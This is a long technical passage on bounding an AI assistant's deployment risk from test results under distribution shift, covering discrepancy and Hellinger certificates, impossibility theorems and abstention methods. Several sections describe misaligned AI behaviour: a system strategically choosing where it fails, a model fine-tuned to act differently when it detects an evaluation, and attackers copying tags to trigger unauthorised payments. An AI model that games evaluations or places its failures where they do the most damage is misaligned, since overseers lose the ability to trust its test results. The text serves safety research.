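where D is the VC dimension of the class and n the number of unlabelled tasks from each distribution. Conjunctions over 20 attributes have a VC dimension of 20. With a million tasks from each side the margin is 9.7 percentage points, or 4.8 with the factor of 2 that the proof supports. Counting the 3.5 billion conjunctions and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each pair reduces it to about one point.

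Computing the discrepancy is harder than collecting the samples needed to estimate it. Stavropoulos notes in a conference poster, *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, that testing whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no efficient method is known or expected. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance with classifiers trained to separate the two sets of inputs. An approximation that misses the worst pair of rules makes the distance look too small, and the resulting ceiling may be false. For a very flexible class, such as large neural networks, restricting the comparison to the class also gains little, because the networks can disagree on almost any set of inputs and the discrepancy approaches the total variation distance.

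λ is different, because computing b(h*) requires the right answers on deployment inputs, and unlabelled logs contain none. Consider a class of rules that read only the "approved" tag. In the tests, half the requests are authorised and tagged and half are neither. After release, attackers copy the tag, so that 49% of requests are authorised and tagged, 1% are tagged without authorisation and 50% are neither. The share of tagged requests is still 50%, so no pair of these rules changes its rate of disagreement, and the discrepancy is exactly zero. The best rule in the class, "act if tagged", now has a deployment risk of 1%, all of which is in λ. No quantity of logged tags would reveal it.

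A lab could estimate λ from labelled deployment tasks, but it would have to estimate the risk of many hypotheses at once. Measuring *b* directly for a finished system would take fewer labels. The bound is therefore mainly useful to someone who has a reason to believe that λ is small. The usual reason is that one rule in the class is right both before and after release, which makes λ zero and reduces the bound to test risk plus discrepancy, the version on the Stavropoulos poster. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter for a new user. People receive different mail but mostly agree about what counts as spam, so one good rule for everybody probably exists, but it is less obvious that one rule about permissions suits every employer.

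The bound can also help a developer decide how to weight training data. If the developer has a few labelled deployment examples, and weights the error on them by α in training and the error on test-like data by 1 − α, the weighted risk differs from the deployment risk by at most (1 − α) × (d/2 + λ). A larger α reduces this maximum difference but makes the result depend more on the small deployment sample.

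### Certificates over a set of distributions

A *distributionally robust* certificate is a single upper bound on risk that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of P. Many use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. These certificates require a limit on how quickly the loss can change as the input moves. That limit is hard to compute for large networks, and it doesn't exist for a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the first unauthorised action.

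Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid this requirement with the *Hellinger distance*,

H(P, Q) = √( ½ × Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. Their certificate needs only a bounded loss and the average and variance of that loss under P. It does not depend on how the system works inside.

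For a loss of 0 or 1, the certificate has a simple geometric proof. Represent each distribution by an arrow whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. Every such arrow has length 1, and the angle φ between the arrows for P and Q satisfies cos φ = 1 − H². The part of P's arrow that lies in the failure region has squared length *a*, so P's arrow makes an angle of arcsin √a with the harmless directions. Q's arrow can tilt away from them by at most φ more. As long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees,

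b ≤ sin²(arcsin √a + φ).

For *a* = 0.1% the first angle is 1.8 degrees, and a Hellinger distance of 0.1 adds 8.1 degrees. The ceiling is therefore 3.0%, or 30,000 unauthorised actions. Distributions this close can have a total variation distance of 0.14, for which the additive bound would give about 14%. A small Hellinger distance allows a lot of probability to move between common inputs but only a little to move into a rare region. Because some can still move there, the ceiling stays at 2% even if *a* falls to zero, so this certificate also limits how much a lab can gain from more testing.

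Weber and colleagues computed certificates with 99% confidence for image classifiers as large as EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and for the language models BERT and DeBERTa. They also drew 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for an image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, with a clear gap, because random changes are rarely the worst case and a certificate for a given distance covers every shift of that size, including many that change more than the mix of classes.

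Another of their experiments resembles the case of the assistant that learned the tag. They coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 green and from 5 to 9 red for training, then reversed the colours. The classifier relied on colour, so it separated the two groups perfectly in training and failed on the reversed images. The certificates were quite tight in this experiment because, for a system that makes no errors on P, the ceiling equals the share of reversed images in the mixture. That share is also the true error rate if the classifier gets every reversed image wrong. If reversed images make up 1% of the mixture, for example, the Hellinger distance is 0.07 and the ceiling is 1%.

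The experimenters knew that share because they made the mixture themselves. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem in practice.

In the credal learning theory of Caprio and colleagues, if the tests come from one member of the set of distributions and deployment follows another, the ceiling rises by the set's diameter. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two members. With a diameter of 0.05, the assistant's ceiling is again 5.1%. Adding more varied companies to the set makes it more plausible that the set contains the next company, but also tends to increase the diameter, which raises the ceiling.

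One way to build the set is to mix each fitted distribution with a small share of any other distribution. With a single fitted distribution and a share of 1%, the ceiling is about 1.1%. Caprio and colleagues do not guarantee that the true distribution lies in the set, leaving that to future work, and they have so far run only experiments on synthetic data.

### When only the mix of tasks changes

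A lab may be fairly confident that each kind of task will look much the same after release and that only the proportions of each kind will change. Under this assumption, the upper bounds on deployment risk can be much lower, because the lab can use its test results for each kind separately.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed training algorithms for this case. The algorithms are designed to keep unfair behaviour within a set limit, such as a false-positive rate below 20% for women, when the racial mix of applicants changes. If the new proportions are known, the algorithm weights each observation by the ratio of its group's new share to its old one. Otherwise the user gives an interval for each group's share, and the algorithm searches those intervals for the mix that produces the highest upper bound on unfair behaviour. If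 that bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. Giguere and colleagues report that, on census records and Brazilian university entrance data, existing methods sometimes violated the constraints after the shift, while theirs did not.

The paper's implementation calculates the ceiling with Student's t-test, which is exact only if the observations follow a normal distribution. If the assistant passes all 3,000 tests, the average loss and its standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test ceiling is zero for every mix of tasks, even though the assistant could still fail in deployment. The method can use other confidence intervals, and it must do so when failures are rare.

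Reliability engineers have derived a suitable one. The nuclear industry tests the systems that shut down a reactor by simulating various kinds of incident, and calls the proportions in which these occur in use the *operational profile*. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, ask what a clean run shows when the operational profile differs from the test profile. Let mᵢ be the number of tests of kind i and Qᵢ that kind's share in deployment. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

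b ≤ ln(1/δ) × max over i of (Qᵢ / mᵢ).

The proof extends the zero-failure bound. If aᵢ is the failure rate on tasks of kind i, a clean run has probability at most e^(−Σ mᵢaᵢ). The lab can therefore exclude every combination of failure rates for which Σ mᵢaᵢ is above ln(1/δ). Among the remaining combinations, the deployment risk Σ Qᵢaᵢ is largest when all the failures belong to the kind with the highest Qᵢ/mᵢ, which gives the formula. If deployment has the same proportions of each kind as the tests, every Qᵢ/mᵢ equals 1/m and the formula reduces to the ordinary bound. Otherwise the ordinary bound is multiplied by the largest ratio between a kind's share of deployment and its share of the tests, so this is the density-ratio bound applied to kinds of task.

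Bishop and Povyakalo give an example that also has 3,000 clean tests and 95% confidence. One of its five kinds of incident accounts for only six tests, or 0.2%. If that kind makes up 10.2% of incidents in use, the formula raises the ceiling from 0.1% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%.

A modest number of extra tests offsets most of the shift's effect on the ceiling. Another 300 clean tests of the rare kind reduce the worst-case ceiling to 0.22%. With 300 more of each of the five kinds, a 50% increase in testing, the ceiling stays at 0.1% as long as no kind's share rises by more than ten percentage points. Of the bounds so far, this one seems to offer the most protection for the added testing. A lab that knows nothing about the future mix can run 3,000 clean tests of every kind, which keeps the ceiling at 0.1% for any mix of those kinds. With 20 kinds, this takes 60,000 tests.

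But the premise about each kind of task is hard to meet. "Reply to an e-mail" is a reasonable category for planning tests, but in deployment it may include e-mails that attackers wrote for this particular assistant. Putting those e-mails in a separate category would help only if the lab could sample them.

Bishop and Povyakalo also apply their formula to parts of a program instead of kinds of incident, which suggests a version for an assistant's tools. Suppose the tests included 100 clean calls to a payment tool, and deployment averages one such call per ten tasks. If no other tool has a higher ratio of use to testing, the ceiling is 3 × 0.1/100, or 0.3%. This holds only if every failure belongs to some tool call and the failure rate per call doesn't depend on what the assistant was doing beforehand. The second condition seems doubtful for a language model, because its behaviour depends on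 everything in its context.

### Where the radius comes from

A lab can also start from the risk it will accept and calculate how large a shift the bounds allow. Suppose it will accept at most 5,000 unauthorised actions in 1,000,000 tasks, or 0.5%. After 3,000 clean tests, the bounds support that limit only if the total variation distance is at most 0.004, the Hellinger distance is at most 0.028, or the density ratio is at most 5. Someone must then argue that deployment will meet one of these conditions.

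Earlier releases give some support for an assumed limit on the density ratio. If the ratio stayed below 5 in all of the last twelve releases, the zero-failure bound applies to releases as it does to tasks. Even if the releases were independent draws from one source, the chance that the next one exceeds the limit could still be as high as 22%. The twelve ratios would also be estimated from broad categories, which tends to make them too low. And a release with new abilities may attract tasks that no earlier release received.

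*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption an explicit part of the certificate it uses to decide whether learned controllers for industrial processes are safe to use. The operator writes a "deployment contract" that specifies the distribution of operating conditions, with 70% normal conditions and 30% stress such as sensor noise or delays. The method simulates a controller near the conditions where it starts to fail and predicts how often it will fail under the contract. It adds a margin calculated from 500 other controllers and approves the controller only if the total is at most 5%. In unclear cases, a conventional controller takes over.

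In simulations of papermaking and a standard chemical process, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved failed (its false-go rate), compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest, because it only limits to 10% the chance that a controller is both approved and unsafe. If the method approved only a fifth of all controllers, half of those could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. Jang and colleagues also assume that the new controller comes from the same source as the ones used to calculate the margin, which would be hard to defend for an AI lab with a handful of very different models. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the plant operates outside the contract.

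Attackers make the radius especially hard to justify, because they choose their inputs after the release. Once they know one input that leads to an unauthorised action, they can send it as often as their access allows, so its density ratio may be enormous. Their share of the tasks, c, is more manageable, because the company can reduce it by restricting which web pages and messages the assistant reads. If no other task becomes more than w times as common, the combined bound gives b ≤ w × a + c. With c = 0.2% and w = 3, the ceiling is 0.5%. The company can check c against its access controls, but w remains a guess about what its users will ask for.

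## Why tests alone cannot bound the risk of an unconstrained deployment

Each upper bound on deployment risk in the last section required a limit on how far deployment could differ from the tests, and someone had to justify that limit. An *unconstrained* deployment has no such limit. Users and attackers may send the assistant anything, and it acts on every task it receives.

Suppose one assistant never takes an unauthorised action, and a second behaves identically except that it pays every invoice from one supplier without approval. If no test involves that supplier, both assistants produce the same 3,000 results, so any estimate of deployment risk calculated from those results is the same for both. But if 10% of deployment tasks involve the supplier, the true risks are 0 and 10%, and the estimate must be wrong by at least five percentage points for one of the assistants. Neither a better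 calculation nor more tests without that supplier would reduce this minimum error.

If a lab settles for a ceiling on the risk, the only one that holds for every pair of this kind is 100%, because the supplier's share of the tasks could be anything up to 100%.

### Failure regions that tests rarely reach

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends this argument to failure regions that the tests could reach but probably won't. The work is a single-author preprint from February, so its proofs need checking. Suppose the failure region has share *a* under test and *b* under deployment, and the loss there is L higher than elsewhere. Then, for at least one of two systems, any estimate of deployment risk from m independent tests has an expected error of at least

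(bL/4) × (1 − a)^m.

The proof starts with a safe system and a second system that differs from it only inside the failure region. Their deployment risks differ by bL. On a single test, the two systems can give different results only if the input falls in the failure region, which happens with probability *a*. If both systems are tested on the same m inputs, all their results agree with probability at least (1 − a)^m. The total variation distance between the distributions of their results is therefore at most 1 − (1 − a)^m.

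The next step is a standard argument named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. It supposes that a fair coin toss decides which of the two systems the lab tests. An estimate below the midpoint of the two risks amounts to a guess that the lab has the safe system, and an estimate above it to a guess that the lab has the unsafe one. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least bL/2. When the distributions of the two systems' test results are at total variation distance t, even the best guess is wrong with probability (1 − t)/2, which here is at least (1 − a)^m/2. Multiplying this by bL/2 gives the formula, which bounds the expected error averaged over the two systems. The expected error for at least one of them must therefore be at least that large.

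This proof is sound, but a shorter one doubles the bound. Whenever both systems would produce the same test results, the lab makes the same estimate for both, so its two errors add up to at least bL and average at least bL/2. The 4 in the formula can therefore become a 2.

Suppose a region's share is one in 100,000 under test and 10% under deployment, and L is 1. With 3,000 tests, (1 − a)^m is 0.97. The published formula gives an error of about 2.4 percentage points, about 24 times the certified 0.1%, and the sharper version gives about 4.9 points. If a lab knew it had one of these two systems, it could keep its error to about 4.9 points by reporting 4.9% after a clean run and 10% after a failure.

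The zero-failure bound correctly puts the test risk below 0.1%, since the true test risk is 0 for one system and 0.001% for the other. The problem is the density ratio, because inputs in the failure region are 10,000 times as common after release. If no input could become more than ten times as common, *b* would be at most 10 × *a*, and even the sharper formula would give at most 0.06 percentage points for 3,000 tests, whatever the value of *a*.

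Running more tests helps only once the number of tests, *m*, approaches 1/*a*, where *a* is the region's share. If *a* is one in 100,000, the lab needs about 300,000 tests to hit the region with 95% probability. But the lab doesn't know *a*, so it can't tell when it has run enough. Even 300,000 tests without a failure would probably have missed a region with a share of one in ten million.

Srivastava argues that such regions arise naturally, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer who lives somewhere snowy may drive in snow on almost every trip, so *b* is close to 1 for that customer even though *a* is tiny.

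### When the tester chooses the inputs

A tester doesn't have to wait for snow to turn up in a random sample. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose each input in the light of earlier results and may use inputs that the test distribution would never produce. To make their choices useless, the proof picks the failure region at random, so that every input has the same probability *a* of belonging to it and there is no pattern to discover. However the tester chooses, m queries reach the region with probability at most ma. The resulting lower limit on the expected error is

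(aL/4) × (1 − ma).

This limit is much weaker than the one for random tests because it contains *a* where the other contains *b*. Deployment inputs are no more likely than the tester's queries to hit a region without any pattern, so the region's expected share of deployment is also *a*. When *a* is one in 100,000, the formula gives an error of about 2.4 failures in a million tasks. With 3,000 queries, no value of *a* brings the error above 0.002 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the certified ceiling. The theorem shows that a tester can miss risks of order *a*, but not that a tester who chooses inputs well would miss a deployment risk of 10%. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of querying would find certain failure regions, even ones that cover all of deployment.

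The published proof of the second theorem has a gap because it treats the faulty system's deployment risk as a fixed number, although that risk depends on where the random region falls. Averaging over the possible regions before comparing the two systems closes the gap, provided the queries cover no more than half of the deployment distribution. The assistant easily meets this condition, since almost all its deployment tasks are new.

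Other parts of the preprint have more serious problems. One extension covers systems that differ only partly inside the failure region, but its formula gives zero in the case where it should match the main theorem. Another result concerns *probes*, which read a system's internal activations to detect when it is in the failure region. Srivastava claims that probes get around the limits on black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs. But the proof still contains a passage where Srivastava notices that an earlier formula was wrong and replaces it. The proof also uses the size of the whole sample in place of the small number of test tasks that the probe flags.

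The probe result also assumes that the lab has samples from the deployment distribution, which it lacks before release. For a perfect probe, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 990,000 deployment samples. If the lab could label 18,500 of them, it could count the failures and get the same error and confidence from Hoeffding's inequality.

These weaknesses matter for the paper's conclusion that additional layers of safety are "mathematically necessary". The theorem about random tests shows that, for some pairs of systems, the lab needs something besides the test results, but it does not show that the lab needs a probe, a change to training or any other particular safeguard. A justified limit on the density ratio would also be enough.

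### Unchanged rules and similar inputs

A lab that replaces an existing system also has unlabelled logs of real tasks. Researchers on *domain adaptation*, the problem of learning from one distribution to perform well on another, have studied this combination of labelled test data and unlabelled deployment inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions a learner might rely on: that the right answers stay the same after release, that the discrepancy between the test and deployment inputs is small, and that one rule in the hypothesis class does well on both distributions (a small λ).

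| Assumptions | Enough for low deployment risk? |
|---|---|
| Small discrepancy and small λ | Yes |
| Unchanged answers and small discrepancy | No |
| Unchanged answers and small λ | No |

A payment filter illustrates the middle row. Suppose each of its possible rules approves every payment below some spending limit. The test payments are all for an odd number of cents up to $100, the deployment payments are all for an even number, and every test payment is authorised. Two limits give different results only for payments between them, and any such range contains almost equal shares of the odd and even amounts, so the discrepancy is at most 0.02%.

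A company's policy might be to authorise every payment or to authorise only odd amounts. Neither policy changes on release, both fit all the test labels, and the unlabelled logs are the same under both, so no learner can tell which policy is in force. Whatever the filter does with even amounts, its deployment risks under the two policies add up to 100%, so under one of them the risk is at least 50%. A lab estimating the risk of a finished filter has the same problem as a lab training one, and more unlabelled logs would not help either of them.

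For the last row, suppose instead that every test payment is below $100 and authorised, and every deployment payment is between $100 and $200. The policy might set the limit at $100 or at $200. Either way, one rule in the class is right both before and after release, so λ is zero. But the tests fit both limits equally well, so the learner again faces a risk of at least 50% under one of them.

The same problem can arise when distributions overlap, as real ones usually do, so it isn't limited to artificial examples like odd and even cents. Ben-David and colleagues note that the tests could include the deployment inputs with such a small probability that a finite sample would still miss them. They conclude that the assumption of unchanged answers is "in a sense irrelevant" here. It can't replace either of the other two assumptions, and it adds nothing when both hold.

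A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs. This reweighting reduces the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero in one example, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in another. The labelled data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in both examples, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help.

Assuming a limited density ratio does not always rescue the learner either. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. The slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) give the exact statement. No input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the tests, the right answers don't change, and the learner knows a class of VC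 dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for deployment. To achieve a deployment risk of ε with probability 1 − δ, the labelled and unlabelled examples together must still number at least

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N ),

where N is the number of possible inputs. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 960 examples for inputs with 20 yes-or-no attributes, which is quite manageable. For 60 attributes it is about a billion. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper, but a billion logged tasks is a lot for a lab that has not yet released its system.

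This is consistent with the bound *b* ≤ w × *a*, which limits the deployment risk to twice the test risk. The known class may not contain a good rule for the tests, so the learner may never achieve a low test risk. Ben-David points out that if the class does contain a perfect rule for the tests, the learner can fit the test data and needs no deployment data. The theorem therefore restricts what a developer can learn, but doesn't affect an assistant that has already passed the tests. With *a* below 0.1% and w = 2, that assistant's deployment risk is at most 0.2%.

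Another approach is to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same right answer. A learner can then copy the answer from the closest test example. One term in the guarantee for this method shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d + 1)), where m is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With 20 dimensions, halving that term takes about two million times as many examples. The assumption is also doubtful for permissions, since adding the word "not" to a long message can reverse the right answer.

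### Checking that two distributions match

A lab may need an enormous number of samples to show from its logs that the deployment inputs come from nearly the same distribution as the tests, which would remove many of these difficulties. The check can depend on seeing the same input more than once, and with N equally likely inputs, a repeat becomes likely only after roughly √N samples. This is why two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, but a deployed system can receive vastly more than 365 distinct inputs.

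Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly over N possibilities, while deployment uses only half of them, chosen at random and unknown to the lab. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5, which is large. But until some input appears twice, a sample from either distribution is a list of different inputs in random order, and no method can tell which distribution it came from. Repeats become likely only after about √N samples. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, N is about 10^30, so the lab needs on the order of 10^15 samples. That number grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.4 for each additional attribute. Stavropoulos cites this kind of problem, known as uniformity testing, as a reason researchers cannot in general certify a learner by estimating the statistical distance between training and deployment.

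The hidden set can be much smaller than half of the inputs. If deployment consists entirely of a random millionth of the 10^30 inputs, and the assistant fails on exactly those, its test risk is one in a million and its deployment risk is 100%. It passes all 3,000 tests with probability 99.7%. A million logged inputs would not reveal the shift on their own, because they almost certainly contain no repeats. Checking what the assistant did on a single logged task would expose the problem.

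Most real shifts are far easier to detect because they have some pattern, such as longer messages or a new tool's name. A classifier trained to tell logged tasks from test tasks could detect such a pattern, but if it found none, the lab still couldn't conclude that the distributions match.

### Errors in the worst places

Even a correct upper bound on the deployment failure rate may offer little reassurance if the system could choose where it fails. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute raised this problem when it described its research agenda in May 2025. The team hopes to base part of the case for a system's safety on proofs that training makes the system honest. Such proofs usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, and standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed according to the underlying data. In the worst case for safety,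 a sufficiently advanced system controls those failures strategically.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the assistant fails on 1,000 of its 1,000,000 tasks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 tasks involve large transfers, and that a failure would cost $10 million on each of these and $100 on any other task. If the 1,000 failures are spread at random over the tasks, the expected loss is about $1.1 million. If they include all 100 large transfers, the loss is about $1 billion.

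Measuring loss in dollars instead of counting failures accounts for this difference, but the tests can still miss the most expensive failures. Large transfers make up one task in 10,000. A system that fails on all of them and nothing else would pass all 3,000 random tests 74% of the time, even without any shift. The lab can add more large transfers to its tests, but it has to know which tasks would do the most damage, and a capable system may judge that better than the lab does.

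UK AISI suggests continuing to train the system during deployment to counter the effects of a shift, but says this is not a complete solution where a single dishonest output could be dangerous. It mentions averaging over many outputs so that nothing depends on one response. For the assistant, this could mean requiring several runs to agree before a large transfer. Agreement protects against scattered mistakes, but it would do much less against copies that all choose to fail on the same transfer. UK AISI's agenda also includes forcing a system to pick at random among acceptable answers, so that it can't select the one that serves some other purpose. UK AISI lists formally defining such a method as an open problem.

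### Verifying alignment from behaviour

Two other works from 2026 concern whether good behaviour in tests can show that a system is *aligned*, meaning that it would act as its developers intend in situations they haven't tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two systems that behave identically in every situation an evaluation covers but differently elsewhere. No test of behaviour within that evaluation can distinguish them. This conclusion follows almost by definition, because the argument assumes that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

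In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the lava, but in deployment the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava regardless, one needs the guardrails to find its way, and one takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. All three pass the tests, so the results can't distinguish between the reliable agent, the fragile one, and the one that follows a different objective when the guardrails are gone.

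The paper also gives an upper bound on how much a system's behaviour can change after release. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test or in deployment. The total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). If tests looked exactly like deployment, I would be zero and behaviour could not change.

This is a useful target for test designers, but it provides no new assurance. The system's inputs include the tasks themselves, so I measures how much the test and deployment distributions differ, and it is as hard for the lab to bound as any other such measure. The resulting bound is also looser than the one from adding the total variation distance to the test risk. If 1% of deployment tasks are of a kind that never appears in the tests and nothing else changes, I is about 0.0035. The formula then allows the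 probability of an unauthorised action to rise by 8.3 percentage points, while the total variation bound allows a rise of one point.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026) argues from the theory of computation that a verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, while the set of possible inputs is infinite. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have verified every possible action by observation. It is a weaker objection to a statement about risk, which allows some failures. The zero-failure bound uses at most 3,000 tasks and still gives a valid ceiling on risk for the distribution they came from. The paper also defines its verifiers as procedures that see only behaviour, so its argument does not rule out a proof based on the system's code or weights.

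Of the three arguments, Srivastava's is the most relevant to a release decision because only it quantifies the risk that tests can miss. Santos-Grueiro, who is more careful about the implications, accepts that behavioural tests still find faults and provide evidence about the situations they cover, and objects only to treating a pass as proof that a property holds everywhere.

### How much the worst case matters

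All these results concern the worst system that fits the tests, and ordinary training may rarely produce such a system. Srivastava concedes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden failure regions. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This proves that such models can exist, but it is little evidence of how often they arise by accident, because this one was trained to behave that way.

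Whether the lab should worry depends almost entirely on that frequency. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 1% chance that training has produced a system with the failure region described earlier, which covers one in 100,000 test tasks and 10% of deployment tasks, and that the system is otherwise safe. A clean run of 3,000 tests lowers the 1% only to about 0.97%. The expected number of failures in a million deployment tasks is then about 970, which averages over a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of around 100,000.

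Evidence about the chance that a system has a hidden failure region has to come from somewhere other than its tests. The most direct evidence would come from following many systems from the same training process into deployment and checking them there. If 300 independently trained systems showed no hidden failure region, the zero-failure bound would put the chance for the next one below 1% at 95% confidence. But no lab has released 300 frontier models, and models that share data and methods are not independent. A cheaper experiment would train many small models, expose them to shifts their developers had not planned for, and check whether test results predict how they behave. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers, and found that models with almost the same test accuracy behaved quite differently on damaged images. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary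 training avoids the problem, although those differences were easy to see once someone tested the right images.

The reply seems strongest against the theorem about testers who choose their inputs, because that proof requires a failure region with no pattern at all, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce one. A person can describe snow, administrator rights or an unfamiliar supplier, and a tester who thinks of them can test them directly. The theorem about random tests is harder to dismiss, since it requires only a kind of task that is common after release but rare in the tests, and that nobody thought to add to them.

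## Guarantees from rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The impossibility results above assume that the assistant has to act on every task. A system that is allowed to *abstain*, or hand a task back undecided, can keep its failure rate low no matter how much deployment inputs differ from the tests. But this requires its hypothesis class to contain the right rule, and the system may hand back a large share of its tasks.

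### Answering only where all hypotheses agree

The simplest way to decide when to abstain uses the version space, the set of all hypotheses that fit the training data. If they all agree on an input, the system gives their answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the problem is realisable, the labels are correct and the labelling rule stays the same at deployment, the version space contains the right function, so any answer its hypotheses all share is right. The risk on the answered inputs is then zero, as *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes. This holds under any deployment distribution, with no error tolerance ε or failure probability δ.

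The system abstains on every deployment input where at least two fitting hypotheses disagree. The share of such inputs can exceed the earlier disagreement bound on deployment risk, because that bound compares the chosen hypothesis with one rival at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) points out that no error-free system can abstain less often. If two fitting hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be right, so any answer might be wrong.

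In the authorised-or-tagged example, the four rules that fit the tests disagree about a request with a copied tag and no authorisation, so the assistant abstains. If such requests make up 1% of deployment, the assistant hands back 10,000 of the 1,000,000 tasks and takes no unauthorised action. The lab doesn't need to know which rule is right. But the assistant also abstains on authorised requests without a tag, so if the tagging software breaks down for a day, the assistant will do no authorised work that day.

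The learner for the file filter already has half of this guarantee. It drops a requirement only when an approved example violates it, so every conjunction that fits the data approves every file the filter approves. If the employer's policy is a conjunction, the filter never sends a file it should have held back, whatever files it receives after release. The only error it can make is to hold back a file that was safe to send.

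A learner has to abstain much more often when its class is flexible. Suppose every papaya the newcomer has tasted was bad. A tiny rectangle around any other combination of colour and softness still fits the data, so the newcomer has to abstain on every new combination, however many papayas the sample contains. A neural network that can memorise single exceptions has the same problem with almost every input. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) mentions a known case in which the agreement rule accepts no inputs at all.

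A class of rules that is too small is more dangerous. If the lab hides the authorisation record, no remaining rule gives a different answer from "act if tagged", so the assistant acts on every request with a copied tag. Abstaining prevents errors caused by ambiguity within the class, but it doesn't help when the class lacks the right rule.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning rectangles with no errors and few abstentions can take exponentially many examples, even without a shift. They therefore allow a few errors. Their model is called *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives m labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs to accept, and the system abstains on all other inputs.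 With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of deployment inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, plus the share of inputs from P on which it abstains, must be at most ε.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when the problem is realisable:

1. Choose a hypothesis h that fits all the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among all the hypotheses that fit the labelled examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted inputs in the deployment sample.
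3. If it disagrees with h on more than a share ε of that sample, stop accepting any input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return h and the accepted set.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The right function fits the labelled examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong therefore make up at most a share ε of the sample.

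The algorithm also never rejects a labelled example, because all the candidates agree on those. The accepted set depends only on h and at most 1/ε other hypotheses, so a finite class H allows at most |H|^(1/ε + 1) accepted sets. The union bound behind the realisable theorem then limits abstentions on fresh inputs from P to

((1/ε + 1) × ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Reducing this to ε takes about ln|H|/ε² examples, compared with about ln|H|/ε when there is no shift. For a class with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that deployment errors are at most 2ε\* and abstentions on P at most ε\*, where

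ε\* = √( 8d ln(2m) / m ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / m.

They also show that for some classes no learner can reduce the sum of the two shares below the order of √(d/m).

For the file filter, with a VC dimension of 20, the formula requires about 29 million labelled examples and 29 million unlabelled ones to guarantee at most 2% errors and 1% abstentions. Using the number of conjunctions, 3.5 billion, instead of the VC dimension reduces this to about 220,000 labelled examples and 710,000 unlabelled ones. With only 3,000 labelled examples and plenty of deployment inputs, the same method gives a weak guarantee of at most about 9% errors and 9% abstentions. Attackers can also exploit the permitted errors. With ε = 1%, Rejectron may never detect copied tags on 0.5% of requests, which could lead to 5,000 unauthorised actions in the million tasks.

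The unlabelled deployment inputs are essential, because a developer can't tell from the labelled data which of h's errors an attacker will find and repeat. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated such an attacker by repeating handwritten letters that a classifier had misread. They also mixed capitals into the deployment inputs of a system trained only on lower-case letters. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels kept its accuracy high, and most of what it rejected was the attacker's letters and the capitals. A developer can add this variant to a classifier trained separately, but it requires a harder search and may reject inputs unnecessarily.

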